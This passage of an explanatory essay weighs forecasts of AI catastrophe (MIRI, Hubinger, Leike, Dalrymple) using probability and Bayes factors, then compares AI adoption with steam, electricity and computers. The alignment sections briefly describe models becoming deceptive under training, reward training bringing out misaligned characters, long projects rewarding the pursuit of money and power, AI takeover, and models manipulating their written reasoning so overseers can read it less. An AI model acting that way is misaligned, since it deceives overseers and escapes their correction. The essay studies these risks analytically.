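| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| **Mean: 50%** | **Mean: 50%** | **Mean: 25%; median: 9%; geometric mean: 9%** |

The mean of the products, 25%, is exactly the product of the means, 50% × 50%. This holds for any independent inputs. If *A* can be *a*₁ or *a*₂ and *B* can be *b*₁ or *b*₂, then

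(*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2 × (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/2 = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂)/4

and the right-hand side is the average over the four combinations. Uncertainty about the premises therefore does not lower the mean at all. It does pull the median and the geometric mean down, because one low number makes a product tiny and no high number can make up for it. Bates applied the geometric mean to odds, which would give 12.5% here, still half the true mean. He reports that the simple mean of his own simulations stays roughly in line with the 15% proposed by the Future Fund, the charity whose essay contest he was entering.

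The independence assumption is doubtful, because people who think alignment is hard may also tend to think that misaligned AI would be hard to stop. If the two premises in the example always have the same probability, the only possible products are 1% and 81%, and the mean rises to 41%.

For a single decision with no chance to learn more, the mean is the right summary. An insurer who charged 9% of the loss in the example above would go bankrupt, because the event happens 25% of the time. The median is the level that the risk is equally likely to be above or below. The geometric mean of odds has some support as a way to pool several people's forecasts of the same event, but each of Bates's simulated results combines answers from up to six people, so it isn't any one person's forecast.

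People who can investigate before they act need the whole distribution. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a measure that prevents it costs 20. Doing nothing costs 25 on average, so the measure is worth buying. If research could first reveal which of the four combinations is true, people would buy the measure only in the 81% case. The average cost would then fall from 20 to 9.75 units (5 for the measure and 4.75 for the remaining risk), so the research is worth up to 10.25 units. This supports Bates's advice that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. The 1.6% figure does not represent fair betting odds, and Bates concedes that people can dispute whether it does.

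### Near-certain failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Soares explains the main steps of the argument in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Why building superintelligence means human extinction*. He argues that developers can't predict or control AI well because they grow it by training instead of designing it piece by piece, and that AI may behave differently once its abilities cross certain thresholds. He also argues that computer security shows how hard it is to protect a system against an intelligent opponent, and that with superhuman AI nobody would get a second try. MIRI says its research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't intervene soon and forcefully.

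*The problem* (2025), MIRI's written introduction to the subject, adds that not knowing the details is no reason for hope, because most goals a superhuman AI could have are incompatible with human life. The book compares this to predicting that an ice cube will melt, which anyone can do even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, objects that the comparison implies the certainty of a natural law.

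The ice cube melts because nearly all arrangements of its molecules are liquid and nothing steers the molecules towards the rest. Developers do try to steer AI towards particular goals. Suppose only one possible goal in a million is safe, but training makes each safe goal a million times as likely as each unsafe one. The chance of a safe goal is then about 50%. So a large number of unsafe goals doesn't by itself make an unsafe AI likely, and the argument depends on how weakly training controls what an AI wants. *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this control is weak and don't just assume it.

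Their confidence still goes beyond their argument. According to a review in Lawfare, the thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If extinction requires a bad answer to all three, a 90% chance of extinction requires an average of about 97% on each. A commenter on *The problem* estimated that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would cut the chance of a takeover by two-thirds, and doubted that anyone can be very confident about such a period. The argument gives good reason to think that failure is possible, and perhaps likely, but justifying 90% would require much firmer knowledge of how training shapes goals and some reason to think that such a period would not help.

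### Moderate uncertainty

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for faults in its alignment work, considers current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he says that alignment would be manageable if it were about as hard as building the steam engine, but that the evidence does not rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo program. He also revisits three ways that training could go catastrophically wrong, to which he had assigned probabilities nearly two years earlier.

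| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Assessment, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Training by reward brings out a misaligned character that the model can imitate | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long projects, such as running a business, rewards the pursuit of money and power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly encountered yet |

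If the three dangers were independent, the middle values from 2024 would give a 37% chance that at least one of them is catastrophic. Cutting the first danger's probability to 3% lowers that chance only to 34%. The good news concerned the danger Hubinger had thought least likely, so it should not have reassured him much.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that misaligned characters will probably become harder to detect. A weak model that imitates a villain from fiction is easy to detect, but a more capable one could imitate its prediction of what a real superhuman AI would do. A reader's reply argues that the characters should stay at a human level because they come from human writing. It adds that researchers have had great success at detecting deception from a model's internal activity, at least in models they had trained to deceive.

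Hubinger's wide uncertainty follows from his argument that evidence is missing, since missing evidence is a reason to keep several possibilities open. His particular numbers are a matter of judgment, and someone who accepted every step of the argument could assign long projects a probability of 5% or 50%.

### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he was more optimistic than ever. In early 2025 he had worried that more reinforcement learning was making models deceptive. Anthropic then measured the problem with automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Its models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Simple additions to the training data almost eliminated some kinds of misbehavior.

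Leike argues that people don't have to align superhuman AI directly, which he doesn't claim anyone knows how to do. They only need to build AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and they can check such a system because they understand the work. If humans could eventually solve alignment, this AI could solve it faster. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, gives another reason for optimism, which is that AI has improved smoothly. No single new model is therefore likely to gain a decisive advantage, and developers can fail many times and learn from it.

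This is a good argument that alignment may be solvable, but a weaker one that these researchers will solve it. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* points out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same one. Leike's team also made little progress in 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge, which are common in alignment research. He suggests ways around this and warns that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." He gives no probability, so he doesn't claim more confidence than his argument supports, but nobody will be able to score his forecast.

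The risk from misalignment also depends on how much effort goes into preventing it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, has estimated that political will, international coordination and heavy investment could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Two people who agree on how hard alignment is can therefore give very different estimates of the risk if one of them expects governments and companies to try much harder.

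### What good behaviour is evidence for

Newer models do better on tests of alignment. Pachocki reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes the same trend across several measures, but judges the improvement too small given the higher stakes. Pachocki also writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning to check their alignment, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and at solving problems without it.

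A Bayes factor is the probability of a finding under one view divided by its probability under another, like the ratios used to compare the two groups in the 2022 tournament. The table uses invented numbers to show how this works for the finding that newer models do better on tests. It divides the view that alignment is hard into two versions, because some people expected trouble to show early and others expect it only once AI surpasses people.

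| View | Probability before | Chance of better test results | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is tractable | 50% | 90% | 64% |
| It is hard, and trouble shows early | 25% | 20% | 7% |
| It is hard, and trouble shows late | 25% | 80% | 29% |

The finding counts heavily against the view of people who expected early trouble, with a Bayes factor of 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5. It barely counts against the view of those who expect late trouble, because they also predicted good results, and the Bayes factor is only 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1. Leike and Hubinger both say that researchers have faced only the easy version of the problem so far, so more results of this kind should not do much to settle their disagreement.

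David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made a much larger revision. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Moving between the midpoints of those ranges takes a Bayes factor of about 12. Someone who had always expected trouble to come late would need about 26 independent findings, each with a factor of 1.1, to revise that much. But Dalrymple says that current models are more aligned than he anticipated, and for someone who expected early trouble, two independent findings with a factor of 4.5 each are more than enough. His revision can therefore be reasonable without Hubinger having to make the same one. However, test results for successive models from the same few companies are not independent, so even Dalrymple should give them less weight than separate findings.

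The loss of readable reasoning is evidence against tractability, though not strong evidence. Suppose this loss had a 50% chance of happening if alignment is tractable and an 80% chance if it is hard in either way. The probability of tractability then falls from 64% to 53%, close to where it started. Someone who thinks capable models would have stopped relying on written reasoning anyway would give the loss the same chance under every view, and should not change their estimate.

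Some experiments could separate the views better. Hubinger recommends training models with a known hidden flaw, so that researchers can measure whether their methods find and fix it. Suppose the chance that overseers reliably catch such flaws in work they cannot check themselves is 60% if alignment is tractable and 15% if it is hard. Success would then raise the probability that alignment is tractable from 53% to 82%, and failure would lower it to 35%. Either result would count for less to people who doubt that a planted flaw resembles one that arises in ordinary training.

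## How steam, electricity and computing spread

Unlike aligning a superhuman AI, adopting a new technology has many precedents, and economists have measured the effects of some of them. Forecasters who expect AI to change the economy gradually usually cite steam, electricity and computers. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), for example, argues from these cases that AI's full economic effect will take time. All three eventually raised productivity, but steam took about 80 years to do so on a large scale and electricity took about 40.

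### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1830 Britain still had only as much steam power as water power, about 165,000 horsepower of each, and steam engines made up only about 1.5% of its capital. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimated how much steam added to British growth over a century and a half.

He used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker into parts. One part comes from giving each worker more equipment. Another comes from growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the amount that people produce from a given quantity of labour and capital. Steam contributed to both, because Britain installed more engines per worker and the engines became cheaper to run. For stationary engines, such as those in mills and mines, the calculation for 1870 to 1910 goes as follows:

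- **More engines.** Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and the engines earned 2.2% of national income. Their contribution to growth was 3.9% × 0.022, or 0.09% a year.
- **Cheaper power.** The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, that saved £37.7 million a year by 1910, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over 40 years, this is 0.05% a year.

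The total is 0.14% a year. Crafts did similar calculations for railways and steamships.

| Added to yearly growth in output per worker (percentage points) | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

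At these rates, steam raised British output per worker by about 1% in the 70 years to 1830 and by about 28% in the next 80 years.

Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. High-pressure engines needed 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth, but they required much stronger boilers, and textile mills could not use them economically until the 1840s. A horsepower cost a Lancashire mill £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo.

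Crafts did not count the gains that steam made possible elsewhere, such as larger factories in cities. These probably came mostly after 1850, so including them would make steam's effect larger but no earlier. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued for counting only steam's contribution to total factor productivity (TFP), because without steam investors would have earned a normal return on something else. By that measure, steam's peak contribution falls by half, to 0.21 percentage points a year, but still comes between 1850 and 1870.

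### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard comparison for computers in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, yet only 3% of American homes had electric lighting by the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work. Factories also adopted electricity slowly. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929.

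Productivity growth sped up even later than adoption. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before the First World War, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929 (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

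The largest gains depended on changes in how factories distributed power:

1. **Line shafts.** A steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows beside it. The whole system turned all day even if few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory.
2. **A motor in place of the engine.** In the 1880s and early 1890s, owners who adopted electricity usually kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine. A single large motor could drive more than a thousand looms.
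3. **Group drive.** From the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off one group while the others ran, and typically used 20% to 25% less coal.
4. **Unit drive.** Finally, each machine got its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through the factory. Without heavy shafts overhead, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could alter one department without stopping the rest.

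Factories saved little money on energy by switching to electric drive. Fuel made up 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving on fuel lowered total costs by less than 1%. Reorganising the factory was worth much more. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Manufacturers with disappointing results may have been less keen to report them, but the gap between 1% and 20% is too large to explain that way.

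Factory owners had good reasons to delay unit drive. It often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Existing factories still worked, and an owner who rebuilt one lost the value of the old equipment. Electricity from large regional power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Investment was then high in the 1920s, so firms could build new plants around unit drive.

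Firms also changed how they managed workers. World War I and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards and tried to keep workers longer. David and Wright argue that this suited electrified factories, where an unreliable worker could disrupt a fast-moving line and where workers running separately powered machines could use more judgment.

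Electrification was one of several causes of the surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites estimates that it accounted for between a quarter and a half of the sector's total factor productivity (TFP) growth in that decade. Britain adopted the same technology with a smaller effect. Its manufacturing TFP grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. David and Wright think Britain's weaker schooling and training explain part of the difference.

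Damron also studied individual factories in North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Factories that electrified increased their output and productivity compared with those that did not. Factories were less likely to electrify if they already had water power, belonged to an individual or a partnership instead of a corporation, or were more than 30 kilometres from a hydroelectric plant. Part of the national delay therefore came from factories that could not get or afford electricity, rather than from adopters still learning how to use it. A later technology would face that part of the delay only if it also needed a costly new network.

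### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018, *The Productivity J-Curve*). In *Computer and Dynamo*, David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electricity. He urged economists to consider longer periods, but also stressed that such transitions depend on chance events along the way.

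American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s. The table uses the growth accounts that Crafts compared with his figures for steam.

| American businesses outside farming (% a year) | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| Part due to computers, software and telecoms equipment | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Part due to everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

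Information technology accounts for the whole acceleration in productivity growth, but it was already responsible for half of productivity growth when Solow made his remark. Solow was looking at total growth, where the contribution of computers was hard to see because other sources of growth had weakened and the total had slowed.

Even in 1974–90, information technology's contribution of 0.68 points a year exceeded steam's highest, 0.41. Over the 28 years in the table, information technology added about as much to American productivity as steam added to British productivity in 150 years. Statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which they could not do for steam engines, but Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds less than 0.2 points a year to the figure for information technology. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) suggests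 that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers so soon.

The computer surge faded in the mid-2000s, whereas electricity's surge opened an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Someone who had correctly predicted a delayed rise in productivity from the history of electricity would have been wrong about how long the rise would last. Economists still disagree about why the computer surge ended. Robert Gordon argues that the most valuable inventions, such as electric lighting and running water, were the easiest to find and are already in use. Others blame weak demand after the financial crisis. A third explanation is that firms were investing in things the statistics miss.

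### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that co-invention, such as redesigned work, retraining and new software, creates assets, but national accounts record few of them as output. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, too low while firms build these assets and too high once the assets start to raise output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year, and it moves some of them to redesigning its processes. Each year of one person's redesign work creates an asset worth one unit, which statisticians do not count. The asset adds 0.2 units of goods in every later year.

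| Year | Workers making goods | Workers building assets | Extra goods from earlier assets | Measured output per worker | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 8 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 18% and then rises to 8% above its starting point. True productivity counts the new assets as output and the use of earlier assets as an input. In year 2 it is (82 + 20) ÷ (100 + 2), or 1. It stays at 1 throughout, because the extra goods in year 4 are the return on earlier work. If the technology also made the firm more efficient, that gain would be additional.

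An outsider in year 2 can't tell whether the 20 workers are building something valuable or wasting their time, because measured output is 82 either way. A dip in productivity is therefore no reason by itself to expect a rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to look for hidden assets. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its software, training and methods. This works only if investors are right, since a stock-market bubble would look the same as a large amount of hidden assets.

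Using this method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of American TFP was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3% a year, so official statistics were still understating growth. By these estimates, 30 years after Solow's remark, the economy as a whole had not yet reached the later stage of the J-curve, when official growth is too high. The statistics had also understated growth before 2004, so hidden investment can help explain the slowdown only to the extent that the understatement increased.

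### What contemporaries expected

People who worked with electric motors often misjudged what they would be good for. Salesmen promised factory owners savings of 20% to 60% on coal, and an engineer at one manufacturer later said that customers had found other, unexpected savings. During the 1890s most engineers advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines.

By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, and an engineer named G. S. Dunn was confident that it would "soon be adopted for even very small machines." He was right about the direction, but group drive remained common through the First World War, and an engineer was still defending it in 1926. Dunn gave no date, so nobody can say whether he was wrong about the timing.

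The best-known forecast about computers, that world demand would be five machines, may never have been made. Agrawal and colleagues say only that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, "allegedly" made it. David and Wright wrote in 1999 that they saw signs of faster productivity growth to come, but they gave no date or probability, and the acceleration had already begun. They also warned against using electricity's history to predict how computers would spread, or even to conclude that a surge in productivity must follow.

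These are a handful of remarks that historians found interesting enough to repeat, so they can't show whether people usually expected too much or too little from new technologies.

### Drawing conclusions from three cases

Crafts puts the lag for steam at about 80 years from Watt's engine, and the lag for electricity at about 40 years from the first commercial power stations. For computing, the lag from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to the acceleration of 1996 was 25 years. Kishtainy concludes that society has become better at exploiting new technologies. Better science is a plausible reason, since Crafts blames much of steam's delay on the primitive science of the time. But three lags of different lengths would fall in descending order one time in six by chance, so the pattern is weak evidence of a trend.

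The length of the lag also depends on when one starts counting. Agrawal and colleagues say that information technology has been spreading since the 1950s, which would make its lag about 45 years, slightly longer than electricity's. But computers were already adding more to growth in 1974–90 than steam ever did, so one could argue that they had hardly any lag after 1971. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) describes the lag as substantial only for steam and electricity.

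How railways are classified matters as much. Crafts includes them under steam, and they account for 0.26 of the 0.41 percentage points that steam added to annual growth at its peak. Counted separately, railways affected growth quickly. The first major line opened in 1830, and over the next two decades railways added 0.16 percentage points to annual growth. Stationary engines would then be even slower than steam as a whole, with their largest contribution coming after 1870, and the sequence of 80, 40 and 25 years would no longer hold.

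Historians have no agreed rule for deciding which technologies count as general-purpose. Damron notes that almost every list includes steam, electricity and information technology, but that economists dispute the concept. One list that David and Wright discuss also has the waterwheel, railways, motor vehicles, lasers, the internet and the factory system, and another scholar would add chemical engineering. David and Wright worry that the idea "may be getting out of hand", since history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. They would treat some entries as parts of a larger change, as they do with the assembly line and electricity. A longer list would give forecasters more cases, but many would overlap.

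Steam, electricity and computing are not independent cases. Power stations used steam to generate electricity, and computers run on electricity. David also chose electricity because he wanted to explain the slow start of computers, so his choice partly explains the resemblance between the two. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, he later offered more evidence against sceptics who thought the two had little in common. This evidence can support the comparison, but it doesn't add a fourth case.

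Forecasters compare AI to steam, electricity and computers because those technologies succeeded. Suppose that people expected ten technologies to transform the economy. None raised national productivity in its first 20 years, and three did later. A historian who studies those three will find that every successful technology started slowly. But a forecaster who sees a slow start should give the technology only a 30% chance of success, because the seven failures started slowly too.

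The history of steam, electricity and computing shows that a technology has not necessarily failed if productivity has not risen after 20 years. David and Wright consider this a legitimate use of the electricity case. But to estimate how often slow starters succeed, historians would need a list of promising technologies drawn up before the results were known.

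## AI measured against earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that governments should not act on probabilities of AI catastrophe, use the history of electricity to make their own forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to affect the economy profoundly, but over decades. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not as something close to a separate species.

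*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into stages that move at different speeds. In a World Bank talk with the same title, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure and a limit on how fast it can move.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Trials with real users | Models become capable before they become reliable |
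| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as by predicting crime or child abuse. Most of these still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

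Danger also slows learning. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of practice on real roads only as far as safety allowed. Where work is less dangerous, developers may still have to adapt AI separately to each industry or even each firm, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten. High test scores are weak evidence of how well AI will do in a particular profession. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's most valuable work, such as preparing a legal filing, has no single correct answer to test against.

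Narayanan and Kapoor say their case for slow change would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so a new benchmark record is not evidence against it. They call slow change their median outcome and give no probabilities, but they do make two testable predictions. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Brier scores could settle the first prediction once someone defines "meaningfully". Both predictions test Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability more than their view of how quickly technologies spread.

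### Later clarifications

Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in September 2025 on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They had once thought that AI only seemed to be spreading faster than earlier technologies because people overrate whatever change they are living through. They now accept that the difference is real, because new abilities reach users instantly, but they think this has made adoption only slightly faster. In a footnote, they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if developers achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation helps build a better one.

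That footnote has since become part of the main claim. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He also calls AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution", which is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. So he and the forecasters who expect rapid change disagree more about speed than about the eventual size of the effect.

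In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They now describe obstacles to adoption as the starting point for analysis. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, someone should ask how to make trials faster.

The exception for self-improvement makes the forecast harder to score. Suppose AI automates AI research in 2028 and the economy changes radically by 2033. Narayanan could say that the exception applied, although he also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Many of his opponents predict that the exception will apply, so a complete forecast would need a probability for it.

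### Software reaches its users at once

Electricity reached a factory only after someone had built a power station and transmission lines, but AI companies can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, over networks and devices that already exist. People who expect rapid adoption often point out that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who have access to a technology don't necessarily use it. ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day.

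When GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically, the use of thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as ordinary product development, but it also slightly supports the view that AI differs from earlier technologies. An AI company can remove an obstacle for all its users at once by changing its software, which a maker of electric motors could not do.

If instant access matters as much as the critics believe, both the hours people spend using AI and the range of work they use it for should jump within months of each major release. Their case would be weaker if most people had tried AI but their hours of use grew only as fast as they learned new habits.

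### AI can help with its own adoption

Firms needed years to work out how to use motors and computers, and the machines could not help them do it. AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, train the staff and suggest a better way to organise the work. Each improvement in AI might therefore shorten the delay before the next one spreads.

Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) relays an argument from the investment firm Citadel Securities that a technology able to improve itself is not therefore adopted faster, because people and institutions still change slowly. How much AI could speed up adoption depends on which delays it can shorten. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to adopt a technology, six for technical work and four for approvals, contracts and negotiations with staff. If AI does the technical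 work ten times as fast, adoption takes 4.6 years (0.6 + 4), less than half the original time, but even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below four years.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the part of adoption that AI can't shorten is often large. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They also report that OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, so adoption still takes skilled human labour.

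The time and staff needed to install AI in a typical firm are a good test of the critics' argument. The argument would gain support if both fell with each generation of models and if firms that started late caught up quickly. If AI companies and consultants instead have to keep hiring installers in proportion to their number of customers, AI is not doing much to help its own adoption.

### Replacing workers without redesigning the work

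Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories, because a motor only supplied power. A firm might be able to use an AI system that could do everything a remote employee does without reorganizing. It would give the system the employee's account, instructions and manager, and would save the employee's salary starting in the first month.

*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, only better. If it will, theahura argues, no jobs will be left for people, however slowly earlier technologies spread. The blogger sees no reason to believe that any human task, including managing other AI systems, is out of reach, since developers can pay people to record themselves doing the task and train a model on the recordings. *Is AI as normal technology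 a misnomer*, a forum post, adds that people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and asks what they would move to if AI took over mental work too.

Narayanan's counterexample is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, because it was obvious that AI would do better within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill. He concludes that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He and Kapoor also expect that as AI takes over existing tasks, people will spend more of their work specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

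Theahura is right that full replacement would remove the main cause of electricity's delay, but a lack of known limits does not show that AI will reach that point soon. Not all firms have to reorganise, either, because new ones can build themselves around AI from the start, as new factories in the 1920s did around unit drive. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, note that companies that were highly digital from their founding adopted earlier forms of machine learning first, since they had less to change.

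It would be evidence for replacement if firms handed whole jobs to AI, left the rest of their work unchanged and saw costs fall at once, or if new firms with very few employees took customers from established ones. Radiology is evidence against replacement, and more cases like it would strengthen that evidence, especially in occupations where no law requires a human to sign off on the work.

### Adoption, profits and productivity

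The newest figures on AI come from a Census Bureau survey reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) and from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). The table compares these figures, and two older estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, with the closest available figures for earlier technologies.

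| Measure | AI | Earlier technology |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use it | A quarter of US businesses, four years after ChatGPT's release | Electricity: 5% of North Carolina's cotton mills in 1905, 83% in 1926 |
| People who use it | 40% of US adults within two years | Personal computers: 20% within three years |
| Use at work | 53% of US employees at least a few times a year, 16% daily | Internet: now part of most knowledge work, after a few decades |
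| Effect on profit | 37% of companies report any | Electric drive: fuel savings of less than 1% of costs, before factories reorganised |
| Effect on output per hour | 0.125% to 0.875% in total by August 2024 (estimate) | Information technology: 0.68% a year in 1974–90 |

AI has spread faster than electricity by the first measure, at about 6 percentage points a year compared with 3.7 for the mills. But a mill had to pay for equipment and a power supply, while a business can count as an AI user even if it uses AI very little and buys no new equipment. The share of factory power that came from electric motors, 25% in 1909, better shows how much factories relied on electricity, but no survey records the equivalent for AI, which would be the share of a firm's work that AI does.

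Surveys of firms also differ in their estimates of AI use. Baily and colleagues found a Census figure of roughly 9% in 2025 consistent with a McKinsey figure of 72%. The Census Bureau surveyed a representative sample of 200,000 firms, most of them small, and asked only about AI used to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. McKinsey heard mainly from large companies and counted AI used in any part of the business, including marketing. The rise in the Census figure from 9% to a quarter shows real growth only to the extent that the Bureau kept its question the same.

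Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the comparison with personal computers is weaker than it looks. Computers were expensive, while anyone could try a chatbot for free, and most early AI users did so infrequently. AI had twice the share of users, so it was behind computers in total hours if the average computer owner spent more than twice as long on the computer as the average AI user spent on AI. In August 2024, AI use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

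Use has grown since then. By May 2026, 62% of Americans used generative AI at home or at work, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled. But Gallup's figures imply that only about three in ten employees who use AI at work use it every day.

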